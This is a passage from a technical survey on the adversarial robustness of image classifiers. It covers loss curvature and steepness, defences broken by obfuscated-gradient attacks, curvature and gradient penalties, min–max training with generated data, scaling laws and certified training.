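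L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ·g + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g is again the input gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the first-order term δ·g is at most ε‖g‖₁, so ‖g‖₁ is the measure of steepness that matters for this attacker. The second-order term is at most ½ε²dν when ν is positive, where ν is the largest eigenvalue of H and therefore the greatest curvature in any direction. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this term could add up to about 1.5 to the loss if ν = 1. Halving ε halves the limit on the first term and quarters the limit on the second.

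Negative curvature bends the loss back down, but it can't protect an image much. The first-order terms at x + δ and x − δ cancel, so the average loss at these two points is L(θ, x, y) + ½δᵀHδ. Cross-entropy is never negative, so neither is this average, and curvature can subtract at most the loss on the unaltered image. That loss is only 0.05 if the network gives the correct label a probability of 95%. As long as the expansion holds, the worst-case loss is at least ε‖g‖₁, whatever the curvature.

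Low curvature also limits steepness, so if a network fits its images well and its loss is nearly linear around them, the loss can't be very steep there. If the curvature near an image is at most ν, a step of length ‖g‖/ν against the gradient lowers the loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2ν), where ‖g‖ is the Euclidean length of the gradient. The loss can't fall below zero, so ‖g‖² is at most 2ν times the loss at the image. With a loss of 0.05, the gradient's length can be at most 3.2 if the curvature is 100, and at most 0.32 if the curvature is 1.

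For a problem with two classes, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the same expansion to bound the length of the shortest ℓ2 change r that flips the label. Let c be the rise in loss needed to flip it. If the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature, the length is exactly

‖r‖ = (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

For other gradients this is a lower bound. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature averaged 0.43 after standard training and 0.90 after the extra adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. The formula gives these lengths for c = 0.5:

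| Curvature ν | Length when ‖g‖ = 1 | Length when ‖g‖ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.090 | 0.095 |

Halving the steepness of the loss at the image doubles the change an attacker needs when the loss is almost linear, but has almost no effect on it when the curvature is 100, because the loss soon becomes steep again away from the image. A robust network therefore needs a loss that is both flat at the image and close to linear around it.

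### Defences that added non-linearity

Several groups nevertheless followed the 2014 prediction and tried to make networks less linear. Goodfellow and colleagues made the first attempt, with deep RBF and quadratic networks, but could not train them to a low error. They describe the choice of unit as a trade-off. A linear unit responds to everything in one direction, so it recognises many versions of a digit but also responds to inputs that aren't digits. An RBF unit responds only near its template, so it may miss a digit that is slightly shifted. Training may have failed because the RBF unit's response is almost flat far from the template, which gives gradient descent little information about where to move the template. The attempt therefore produced no accurate deep network on which to test the prediction.

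Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, took their idea from neuroscience. They estimate that switch-like mechanisms in the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs let only tens to hundreds of inputs add up linearly, far fewer than the attack in the dot-product argument requires. To imitate these mechanisms, they added a training penalty that pushes every unit into saturation, a flat part of its response curve where the output is near 0 or 1 for a sigmoid unit and zero for a ReLU.

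The saturated networks did very well on MNIST against FGSM at ε = 0.25, even without training on adversarial examples. Brendel and Bethge (2017) then built similar networks for a reply, *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*. The last column of the table gives their results with a numerically stable gradient calculation.

| Saturated network | Unaltered images | FGSM | FGSM with stable gradients |
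|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, Nayebi and Ganguli | 97.0% | 94.4% | – |
| ReLU, Nayebi and Ganguli | 95.2% | 94.6% | – |
| Convolutional, Nayebi and Ganguli | 99.3% | 98.5% | – |
| Sigmoid, Brendel and Bethge | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, Brendel and Bethge | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

In the saturated sigmoid network that Brendel and Bethge trained, every entry of the computed gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of the images. FGSM added nothing to these images, so the network classified them as well as before. Brendel and Bethge had no access to Nayebi and Ganguli's code and can't be certain that the original networks would fail in the same way. Nayebi and Ganguli also reported that their networks resisted multi-step attacks, but those attacks need usable gradients too.

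Saturation can leave the decision boundary where it is while making the gradient too small for an attacker to use, much as multiplying all the logits by 1,000 does. The attacker may therefore need exactly the same change to the image as before.

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), including Goodfellow, tried to break the linearity at the input. In *Thermometer Encoding*, they replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, each recording whether the value exceeds a threshold. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The network can then give each level its own weight, so its response to a pixel is a staircase instead of a straight line. They reported that the encoding raised the best accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST. They also presented evidence that it helps networks find more non-linear decision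 boundaries.

Encoding pixel values in discrete steps makes the network's response to each pixel non-linear, but the total response across thousands of pixels can stay about as steep as before. Suppose the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the attacker can change each by 0.031. With ten levels, this moves about 31% of the values across a threshold, and each crossing changes one entry of the code by 1. If the image has d pixels and the weights have average size m, the score can shift by about 0.31md. The score would shift by the same amount, 10 × 0.031 × md, if the network instead multiplied each pixel value by ten and gave it the same weight.

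### What the attacks of 2018 found

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested thermometer encoding and eight other methods from papers at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. They introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255.

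| Defence | Accuracy reported earlier | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 79% | 30% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 46% | 47% |

Thermometer encoding alone gave no measurable improvement over a standard network. Even at ε = 0.015, accuracy was 1%. A network trained adversarially with the encoding was less robust than one trained adversarially without it. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the attack used during training, which was weak against the encoded input. In the min–max view, the encoding made the inner maximisation harder for the defender to solve, so the network was trained on images that were not the worst case.

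The earlier experiments had already given reason to doubt the white-box result. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the encoded network's accuracy to 67%, well below its accuracy under the white-box attack, even though an attacker who knows the network's weights should never do worse than one who doesn't.

Seven of the nine methods relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. The reported results of the other two held up. Both were forms of adversarial training, although the reported accuracy of one was only 16% at ε = 0.015. Most of the broken methods used randomness or cleaned the image before classifying it, so their failure isn't evidence about non-linearity. Thermometer encoding is a direct test, because its developers intended it to break the linearity that causes adversarial examples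 according to the 2014 explanation. Athalye and colleagues tested each method only on its larger dataset, so they didn't attack thermometer encoding on MNIST.

### Thresholds on MNIST

One robust network became less linear without anyone designing it that way. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their PGD-trained MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. With the ReLU that follows, such a filter computes max(0, αx − β) for each pixel value x. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the output is zero until x exceeds 0.5. An attacker limited to ε = 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, so the output stays at zero.

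The three filters have different thresholds, so later layers can protect white pixels too. If one filter starts to respond at 0.4 and another at 0.6, the difference between their outputs is constant both below 0.4 and above 0.6.

The thresholding filters fit the second-order expansion as well as they fit the 2014 prediction. They seem to support the prediction because a threshold is strongly non-linear over the whole range from black to white. But within 0.3 of a black or white pixel, the difference between two such filters is constant, so it is perfectly linear and has no steepness. The filters also depend on MNIST's nearly pure blacks and whites. In photographs, many pixel values lie close to any threshold one might choose.

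Thresholds alone also didn't make a network robust. Mądry and colleagues built the filters and other features of the trained network into new models by hand, without adversarial training. PGD fooled the resulting models on every test image.

### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did the opposite and made networks more linear. They first compared the curvature of the loss at 100 test images before and after the extra adversarial training. They measured curvature by comparing gradients a short distance apart, because a ReLU network consists of linear pieces and second derivatives at a single point can miss how the gradient changes between pieces. Adversarial training greatly reduced the curvature on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

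Lower curvature could be a by-product of some other change that makes the network robust. To test this, they trained networks to have low curvature without training them to classify adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, adds the penalty

‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²

to the ordinary loss, where z is the FGSM direction scaled to length 1 and h sets the length of the step. They chose this direction because the loss tends to curve most strongly along the gradient. The table compares 20 epochs of CURE, starting from a standard network, with the results of Mądry and colleagues at ε = 8/255.

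| Network and test | Standard training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, 20-step PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide network, unaltered images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide network, 20-step PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE and FGSM training use the same direction. FGSM training lowers the loss at the end of a step in that direction, which a network can achieve by bending its loss, whereas CURE penalises the bending, much as GradAlign does. Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain CURE's success. For the wide network, 100 steps of PGD lowered accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that doesn't use gradients left it at 44.5%. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, measured 33.5% accuracy for CURE under AutoAttack, apparently on only about 200 test images.

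These results are strong evidence that lower curvature helps, but they don't separate its effect from that of lower steepness. Gomes measured an average gradient length of 0.0115 for the CURE network, compared with 0.068 for a ResNet-18 with standard training. We would expect this fall from the limit on ‖g‖², since CURE keeps the ordinary loss low while reducing the curvature.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) proposes a training loss with a separate term for each property:

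L(x) + λ·|L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x)| + μ·|δ·∇ₓL(x)|.

Here δ is the allowed change at which the linear approximation is furthest from the true loss, and λ and μ are constants. The second term measures this error, and the third measures steepness along δ. The design relies on the fact that, after any allowed change, the loss is at most the original loss plus the size of the linear prediction plus the largest error in that prediction. If the linear prediction and its error are both small for every allowed change, no allowed attack can raise the loss much.

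In the earlier one-pixel example, where FGSM moved to a point with zero loss, the linear approximation is most wrong at δ = −1. It predicts a loss of −0.4 there, but the true loss is 4. The second term would therefore add 4.4λ to the training loss, whereas FGSM training would have no loss to reduce. Finding δ still takes a multi-step inner optimisation, though with fewer steps than adversarial training needs.

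### Penalising steepness

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, penalised only the first-order term. Their training loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and ε‖g‖₁, both computed on unaltered images. If the loss were linear and the weights equal, this would be exactly the min–max objective, but they weighted the gradient term one and a half times as heavily as the ordinary loss.

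They had reason to expect steepness to matter. ‖g‖₁ averaged 3,892 for a Swin transformer with standard training on ImageNet and 37 for an adversarially trained one of the same design. In the adversarially trained network, ‖g‖₁ averaged 11 on the images that survived a 10-step PGD attack and 76 on those that didn't.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. The adversarial training used three steps of PGD at ε = 4/255.

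| Training | Unaltered images | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At ε = 4/255, the gradient penalty gave about 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in 63% of the time per batch, without training on any attacked images. The gap between the two methods grew from 0.4 points at ε = 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255. Growth is expected from the expansion, because the penalty ignores the curvature term, which grows with the square of ε. Part of the growth may simply be because the adversarial training was designed for ε = 4/255.

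The penalty failed on networks with ReLU units. In a ResNet-50 with ReLUs, it sharply reduced accuracy on unaltered images and barely improved robustness. After Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with GELU, a smooth alternative, the same penalty gave almost the same accuracies as adversarial training, with and without an attack. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 when the unit switches on, so a small gradient at the image doesn't guarantee a small gradient nearby. With smooth units, the gradient changes gradually, so a penalty at one point affects nearby points more. The penalty's success therefore depends on local linearity, although the penalty doesn't measure it.

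A small gradient can also be a misleading sign of robustness when the loss is saturated. A ResNet-50 with standard training withstood 10-step PGD on 0.25% of 10,000 ImageNet images. Its ‖g‖₁ averaged 0.03 on these images, far below the average for any of the robust networks, but AutoAttack fooled it on all 10,000. The tiny gradients had evidently stopped PGD without making the network robust on those images.

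In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues significantly improved robustness by training the gradients to concentrate on the edges in each image, without explicitly penalising the size of the gradients. Robustness may therefore depend on more than the gradient's steepness.

### Comparing steepness and linearity

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss, whereas the 2014 explanation concerns the logits. The difference matters because cross-entropy loss is curved even when the logits are linear. For a linear classifier with two labels and weights w, the curvature of the loss can reach ‖w‖²/4, so steeper logits can produce a more curved loss.

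Gomes avoided this problem by comparing the logit of the predicted label with its linear approximation after a change of 8/255. The linearisation error in the table is the difference between the two, divided by the size of the actual logit. All the networks were trained on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Average gradient length | Linearisation error | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
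| Standard ResNet-18 | 0.068 | 3.9 | 43.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM training, after catastrophic overfitting | 0.397 | 3.4 | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Penalty on the logits' gradients | 0.025 | 0.5 | 18.5% | 10.0% |
| PGD training | 0.020 | 0.4 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| CURE | 0.012 | 0.3 | 40.5% | 33.5% |

The standard network's logits are far from linear at this distance, so "too linear" is a poor description of it. The robust networks are closer to linear and less steep. The network that underwent catastrophic overfitting is the steepest and has no robustness, although it does best against FGSM.

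The two measures don't fully determine robustness. The network with the penalty on its logits' gradients is nearly as flat and linear as the PGD-trained one, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is much lower. At 16/255 the two networks differ more, with linearisation errors of 2.4 and 0.6. The test sample was small, and averages can hide a minority of images on which the network is steep or strongly curved.

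A different kind of curvature also falls with adversarial training. In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) fed videos to image classifiers and measured the angle between successive frame-to-frame changes in each network's internal representation. The angle is zero if the representation moves in a straight line. Every adversarially trained classifier produced straighter paths than its counterpart with standard training, and most produced straighter paths than the raw pixels. Among ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, those with straighter paths tended to be more accurate under the Auto-PGD attack.

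This result describes how a network represents natural movement, whereas the second-order expansion describes how its loss changes under attack. A perfectly linear function keeps straight paths straight but needn't straighten curved ones, so straighter paths don't measure local linearity. The effect also didn't extend to networks trained to outline objects or predict video frames. The study therefore adds evidence that adversarially trained classifiers represent images more stably, but it doesn't test the linear explanation.

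### Which reading the evidence supports

The evidence supports reading "too linear" as "too steep". In the dot-product argument, an attacker shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, which measures steepness. Linearity matters because it guarantees that the many small contributions add up over the whole step. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that a less linear model would resist attack, but their argument better supports reducing ‖w‖₁, or ‖g‖₁ in a deep network. They came close to this conclusion when they called for training methods that produce models "whose behavior is more locally stable".

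Tests of defences support this. Saturation and thermometer encoding added non-linearity, but the versions that others tested lost nearly all their apparent robustness once attackers had usable gradients. Penalties on curvature and steepness gave robustness that survived AutoAttack. The expansion shows that curvature alone can't make a steep network safe. However, a few failed designs don't rule out a non-linear network that resists attack, and the MNIST thresholds show that non-linearity over long distances can help keep a network flat over short ones.

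The other two readings are weaker. Linear behaviour far from the data explains confident answers to noise well, but the perturbation set covers only a small region around each image. Local linearity makes a steep network easy to attack in one step and a flat one reliably robust, but it can't explain why standard training gives the same Swin transformer a gradient about a hundred times as large as adversarial training does.

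## How far min–max training has got

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach". They said that for adversarial training to succeed, the attack used in training must be strong and the network must have enough capacity, meaning enough adjustable parameters to represent a complicated decision boundary. Later work added a third condition, much more training data.

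### Larger networks

Two groups of points in a plane can illustrate why capacity might matter. A straight line may separate the groups, but under an ℓ∞ limit the attacker can move each point anywhere within a small square around it, and the line may cut through some of these squares. A robust boundary has to bend around the squares, which a very small network may be unable to do.

Mądry and colleagues tested how network size affects min–max training on MNIST. They started with a network that had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and a hidden layer of 64 units, then kept doubling its size. The small networks could learn to classify digits by standard training, but PGD training at ε = 0.3 made them give every image the same label. Attacks can't affect a network that ignores the image, and with ten equally common classes, the lowest loss such a network can reach is ln 10, or about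 2.3. If a small network can't get its worst-case loss below 2.3 by using the image, min–max training favours ignoring it. As the networks grew, the loss on attacked images fell.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" compared two PGD-trained networks on CIFAR-10, one of standard size and one with layers ten times as wide. The extra width raised accuracy on unaltered images from 79.4% to 87.3%, but accuracy under 20-step PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%. Limited capacity was therefore not the main obstacle to robustness on this dataset.

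### Transfer between robust networks

Mądry and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes transfer attacks less effective. The table gives the accuracy of one wide CIFAR-10 network on 7-step PGD examples made for a second, which they trained from different starting weights.

| Network under attack | Examples made for a standard network | Examples made for a PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|
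| Standard training | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| PGD training | 86.0% | 64.2% |

Adversarial examples made from a standard network fool every other standard network but hardly affect a PGD-trained one, which classifies 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Examples made from a PGD-trained network lower the accuracy of another PGD-trained network more than that of a standard one. PGD-trained networks therefore still share weaknesses, but these differ from the ones standard networks share.

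The claim that capacity also reduces transfer has weaker support. When attacks were transferred between PGD-trained networks, accuracy was 57.7% for the narrow design and 64.2% for the wide one. Between standard networks, it was 6.6% for the narrow design and zero for the wide one, so the extra width didn't help there. On MNIST, the input gradients of two separately trained networks became less correlated after FGSM training, which would explain part of the drop in transfer.

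### Why robustness needs more data

Mądry and colleagues wrote that, for a given perturbation set, the lowest possible worst-case loss depends entirely on the network's architecture. That is true of the average over all possible images, but training uses only a finite number of them. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with PGD until it fitted the training set fully, even under attack. Its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%. Training had nearly solved the min–max problem for the 50,000 training images, but not for new ones. On MNIST, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack was small.

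To explain the gap, they analysed a simple distribution. The label y is 1 or −1, and each of the d input values equals yθᵢ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The vector θ has length √d, so its entries are typically of size 1. σ can be much larger, up to a constant times d^(1/4). Even so, a single training example is enough to learn a linear classifier with 99% accuracy, whose weight vector is that example multiplied by its label.

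Robust accuracy takes more training examples than ordinary accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues prove that averaging n labelled examples gives a robust error of at most 1% if n is at least a constant times ε²√d, for ε up to 1/4. They also prove that, at the highest noise level and with θ drawn at random, no learning algorithm can do much better than chance under attack if n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed therefore grows roughly as √d, while one example is always enough for ordinary accuracy.

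The dot-product argument explains the difference. Take d = 10,000, entries of θ equal to 1 or −1, and σ = 5.

| Training examples | Average margin | Standard deviation of the margin | Attacker's shift at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,550 | 10,200 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 940 | 3,800 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 560 | 2,500 |

With one training example, each weight is about one part signal to five parts noise. The noise does little harm to ordinary accuracy because it mostly cancels over 10,000 values. But an attacker can exploit every weight, including its noise, to flip about half of the predicted labels. More training examples average out the noise. Here, the linear explanation accounts for a limit on min–max training.

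The distribution of the data also matters. In a second model, inspired by MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels, every input value is 1 or −1. Schmidt and colleagues prove that linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But if the classifier first rounds each value to 1 or −1, a change smaller than 1 has no effect, and a single example is again enough. In their MNIST experiments, adding such a threshold greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness.

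### Robust overfitting

If data are scarce, long training should eventually reduce robust accuracy on test images, as Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. The table gives this accuracy under PGD at its best point during training and at the end. CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

| Dataset | ε | Best during training | End of training |
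|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the decline began shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. In catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, robustness disappears on the training images too.

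The finding changed how researchers saw two years of apparent progress. TRADES, a training loss that balances accuracy on unaltered images against stability under attack, had reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues reached 43.2% with ordinary PGD training by stopping early, though this figure is slightly optimistic because they chose the stopping point on the test set. Larger networks still overfitted in this way. Weight penalties and two common forms of data augmentation worked no better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images sometimes did produce a more robust network, but results varied widely from epoch to epoch.

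### From 44% to 75% on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The table shows how the record on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 has changed. WRN stands for wide residual network, and the two numbers after it give the network's depth and width.

| Network | Generated training images | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 2017 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
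| PGD training with early stopping, WRN-34-20, 2020 | none | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Larger network, WRN-70-16, 2020 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WRN-70-16, 2021 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| WRN-70-16 with a better image generator, 2023 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WRN-94-16, 2024 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse, 2024 | 300 million | 93.6% | 75.28% |

Most of the gain since 2020 came with images produced by diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) kept an earlier training method almost unchanged but replaced its image generator with a newer one. People can't tell the two generators' images apart, but the newer images are statistically closer to real ones. A WRN-70-16 reached 65.54% accuracy under AutoAttack with 1 million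 generated images, 67.92% with 5 million and 70.69% with 50 million. The larger runs also trained for longer, so the number of images doesn't account for the whole difference. The generated images also eliminated robust overfitting.

The diffusion model was trained on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so the method used no new photographs. The lower bound by Schmidt and colleagues holds for any learning algorithm, including one that first trains an image generator, so generated images can't get around such a limit. The improvement therefore means that earlier methods hadn't extracted all the information about robust classification in the 50,000 images.

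Using a larger network also helped more when there was more training data. Wang and colleagues gained about 2 points by moving from a WRN-28-10 to a WRN-70-16 with 1 million generated images, and about 3.5 points with 50 million.

### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more computation could take this approach. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted the formula

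L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the TRADES loss on test images, N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the dataset grows, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. The fitted formula gave good predictions for two sets of images that they had left out of the fit.

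According to the formula, network size and dataset size should grow at about the same rate, and the 2023 network was too large for its dataset. Using the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third as large on more images. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the 2023 network. Their best network reached 73.71% and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train.

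Further gains require far more compute. The formula implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with an unlimited supply of perfect CIFAR-10 images. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. This estimate extrapolates the fit by about nine orders of magnitude and assumes that training methods don't improve, so it shows only that relying on scale alone is impractical.

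Bartoldson and colleagues then tested whether people could recognise the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the images. Assuming people would get all the other images right, average human accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the correct object was no longer clearly visible, so strictly speaking these are not adversarial examples. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network.

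The match between the two estimates of 90% is suggestive but may be partly a coincidence. The attack targeted the network, so 90.46% doesn't measure human robustness. An attack optimised against people might fool them more often. Three raters from one team are also too few to estimate the figure precisely.

### Later results and larger images

The 75.28% in the last row of the table comes from MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal signals. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the MeanSparse network as the most robust of the 98 on this RobustBench ranking.

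Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports a higher figure, 76.4%, after replacing the final layer of the 2024 network with a layer that compares an image's internal representation to a typical one for each class. The original network scored 74.1% in the same tests. These figures aren't comparable with the leaderboard's because they come from a quarter of the test images and the attacks took 40 steps instead of 100. A network's prediction for one image also depends on the other images processed with it. Wang acknowledges that the design obscures gradients, and attacked substitute networks to get around this. Such defences have often failed when other researchers attacked them, so the extra 2.3 points need an independent test.

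On ImageNet, researchers usually test at ε = 4/255. Wang tested the network then ranked first on RobustBench, a Swin transformer with 78.5% accuracy on unaltered images. Its accuracy under attack was 58.3%, and 60.6% with the new final layer, both measured on 5,000 test images.

AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The review also cites evidence that TRADES, which the 2023 and 2024 networks used, masks gradients under some training settings. The record networks' true robust accuracy may therefore be somewhat lower than the table shows.

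### Scale without adversarial training

Large datasets might make networks robust without training on attacks. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered ImageNet pictures by adding geometric masks, inserting objects, changing the artistic style, and applying blur and other corruptions. On average, the share of successful attacks fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so the two effects are hard to separate. Attacks succeeded 10.3% of the time against DINOv2-G, the most robust model. Models trained on about 155 times as many images did almost as well, which suggests that careful selection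 of the images matters more than their number.

These attacks don't use gradients and have no size limit, so the results are weak evidence about robustness to worst-case changes within a small ε. Scale without adversarial training has achieved far less against such changes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that a Swin transformer with standard training had zero accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, even at ε = 1/255. Another alternative to adversarial training is to clean each image with a diffusion model before classifying it. Talluri reports that this method's apparent robustness collapsed once Kassis and colleagues computed gradients through the cleaning step correctly.

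### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks seldom report how accurate a network would be without adversarial training. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 networks on RobustBench. The table gives the average loss of accuracy on unaltered images, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | All networks, against the best standard network | All networks, against a similar architecture | Ten most robust, against the best standard network |
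|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

Comparing an adversarially trained network with a standard network of similar architecture is a better way to measure how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best standard networks often have newer designs or far more training data. But about half of these comparisons use a related architecture instead of the same one.

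On CIFAR-10, min–max training now reduces ordinary accuracy by less than it once did. The 2017 network was about 8 points less accurate on unaltered images than the same design after standard training, whereas the record network, at 93.6%, is only 5.9 points below the best standard network of any design. Robust and ordinary accuracy have also risen together. When Wang and colleagues went from 1 million to 50 million generated images, accuracy rose by 5 points under attack and by more than 1 point on unaltered images. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues describes a conflict between the two that more data can't remove, but at least part of the drop in ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from shortages of data and capacity.

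### Certified training

PGD can fail to find the inner maximum, so certified training minimises an upper bound on it instead. If the bound is low enough for an image, no allowed change to that image can fool the network.

One method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest values each unit can take. Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − 3x₂, both pixel values are 0.5, and ε is 0.1. The lowest possible result is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −1, and the highest is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = 0. A ReLU after this unit therefore outputs zero for every allowed change. The calculation continues layer by layer to the logits. If the lowest value of the correct logit is above the highest value of every other logit, the image is certified.

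The bounds from interval arithmetic can be much too loose. If two units both output x₁, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and gives their difference a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors can build up from layer to layer. Tjeng and colleagues avoided them by using mixed-integer linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to determine exactly whether any allowed change can fool a network. But Rice and colleagues note that certification methods don't always scale to large convolutional networks.

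Other methods limit how fast the network's output can change. If the gap between the correct logit and the next highest is 0.5, and a change of ℓ2 size 1 can reduce the gap by at most 2, then no change smaller than 0.25 can alter the label. *LipShiFT* (2025) applies this idea to a vision transformer, which did less well than the leading certifiable network on every dataset tested. The tests used an ℓ2 ε of 36/255, or 0.14. Changing every CIFAR-10 value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of 1.74, about twelve times as large, so certified networks of this kind are tested on a much easier problem than the networks at the top of the ℓ∞ ranking.

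A certificate also depends on the software that computes it. Talluri cites a benchmark by He and colleagues that revealed bugs in three established verification programs.

### What robustness to one norm leaves open

The min–max guarantee covers only perturbations in the set S. Talluri cites a 2023 benchmark in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, accuracy fell below random guessing, even for models with good average results. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models.

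Zimmerli and colleagues found a similar limit with visible changes. They trained ResNet-50 networks on images covered by coloured geometric masks. The trained networks handled masks in other shapes, but not in new colours. Training against one kind of change can therefore help with closely related ones, but it doesn't produce general robustness.

The min–max formula doesn't require a norm to define S, the set of allowed changes. S could include rotations, colour shifts or changes bounded by several different norms. But the formula doesn't determine which changes belong in S, so someone has to specify them in advance, and the inner maximisation has to remain feasible.

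### Where the remaining gap comes from

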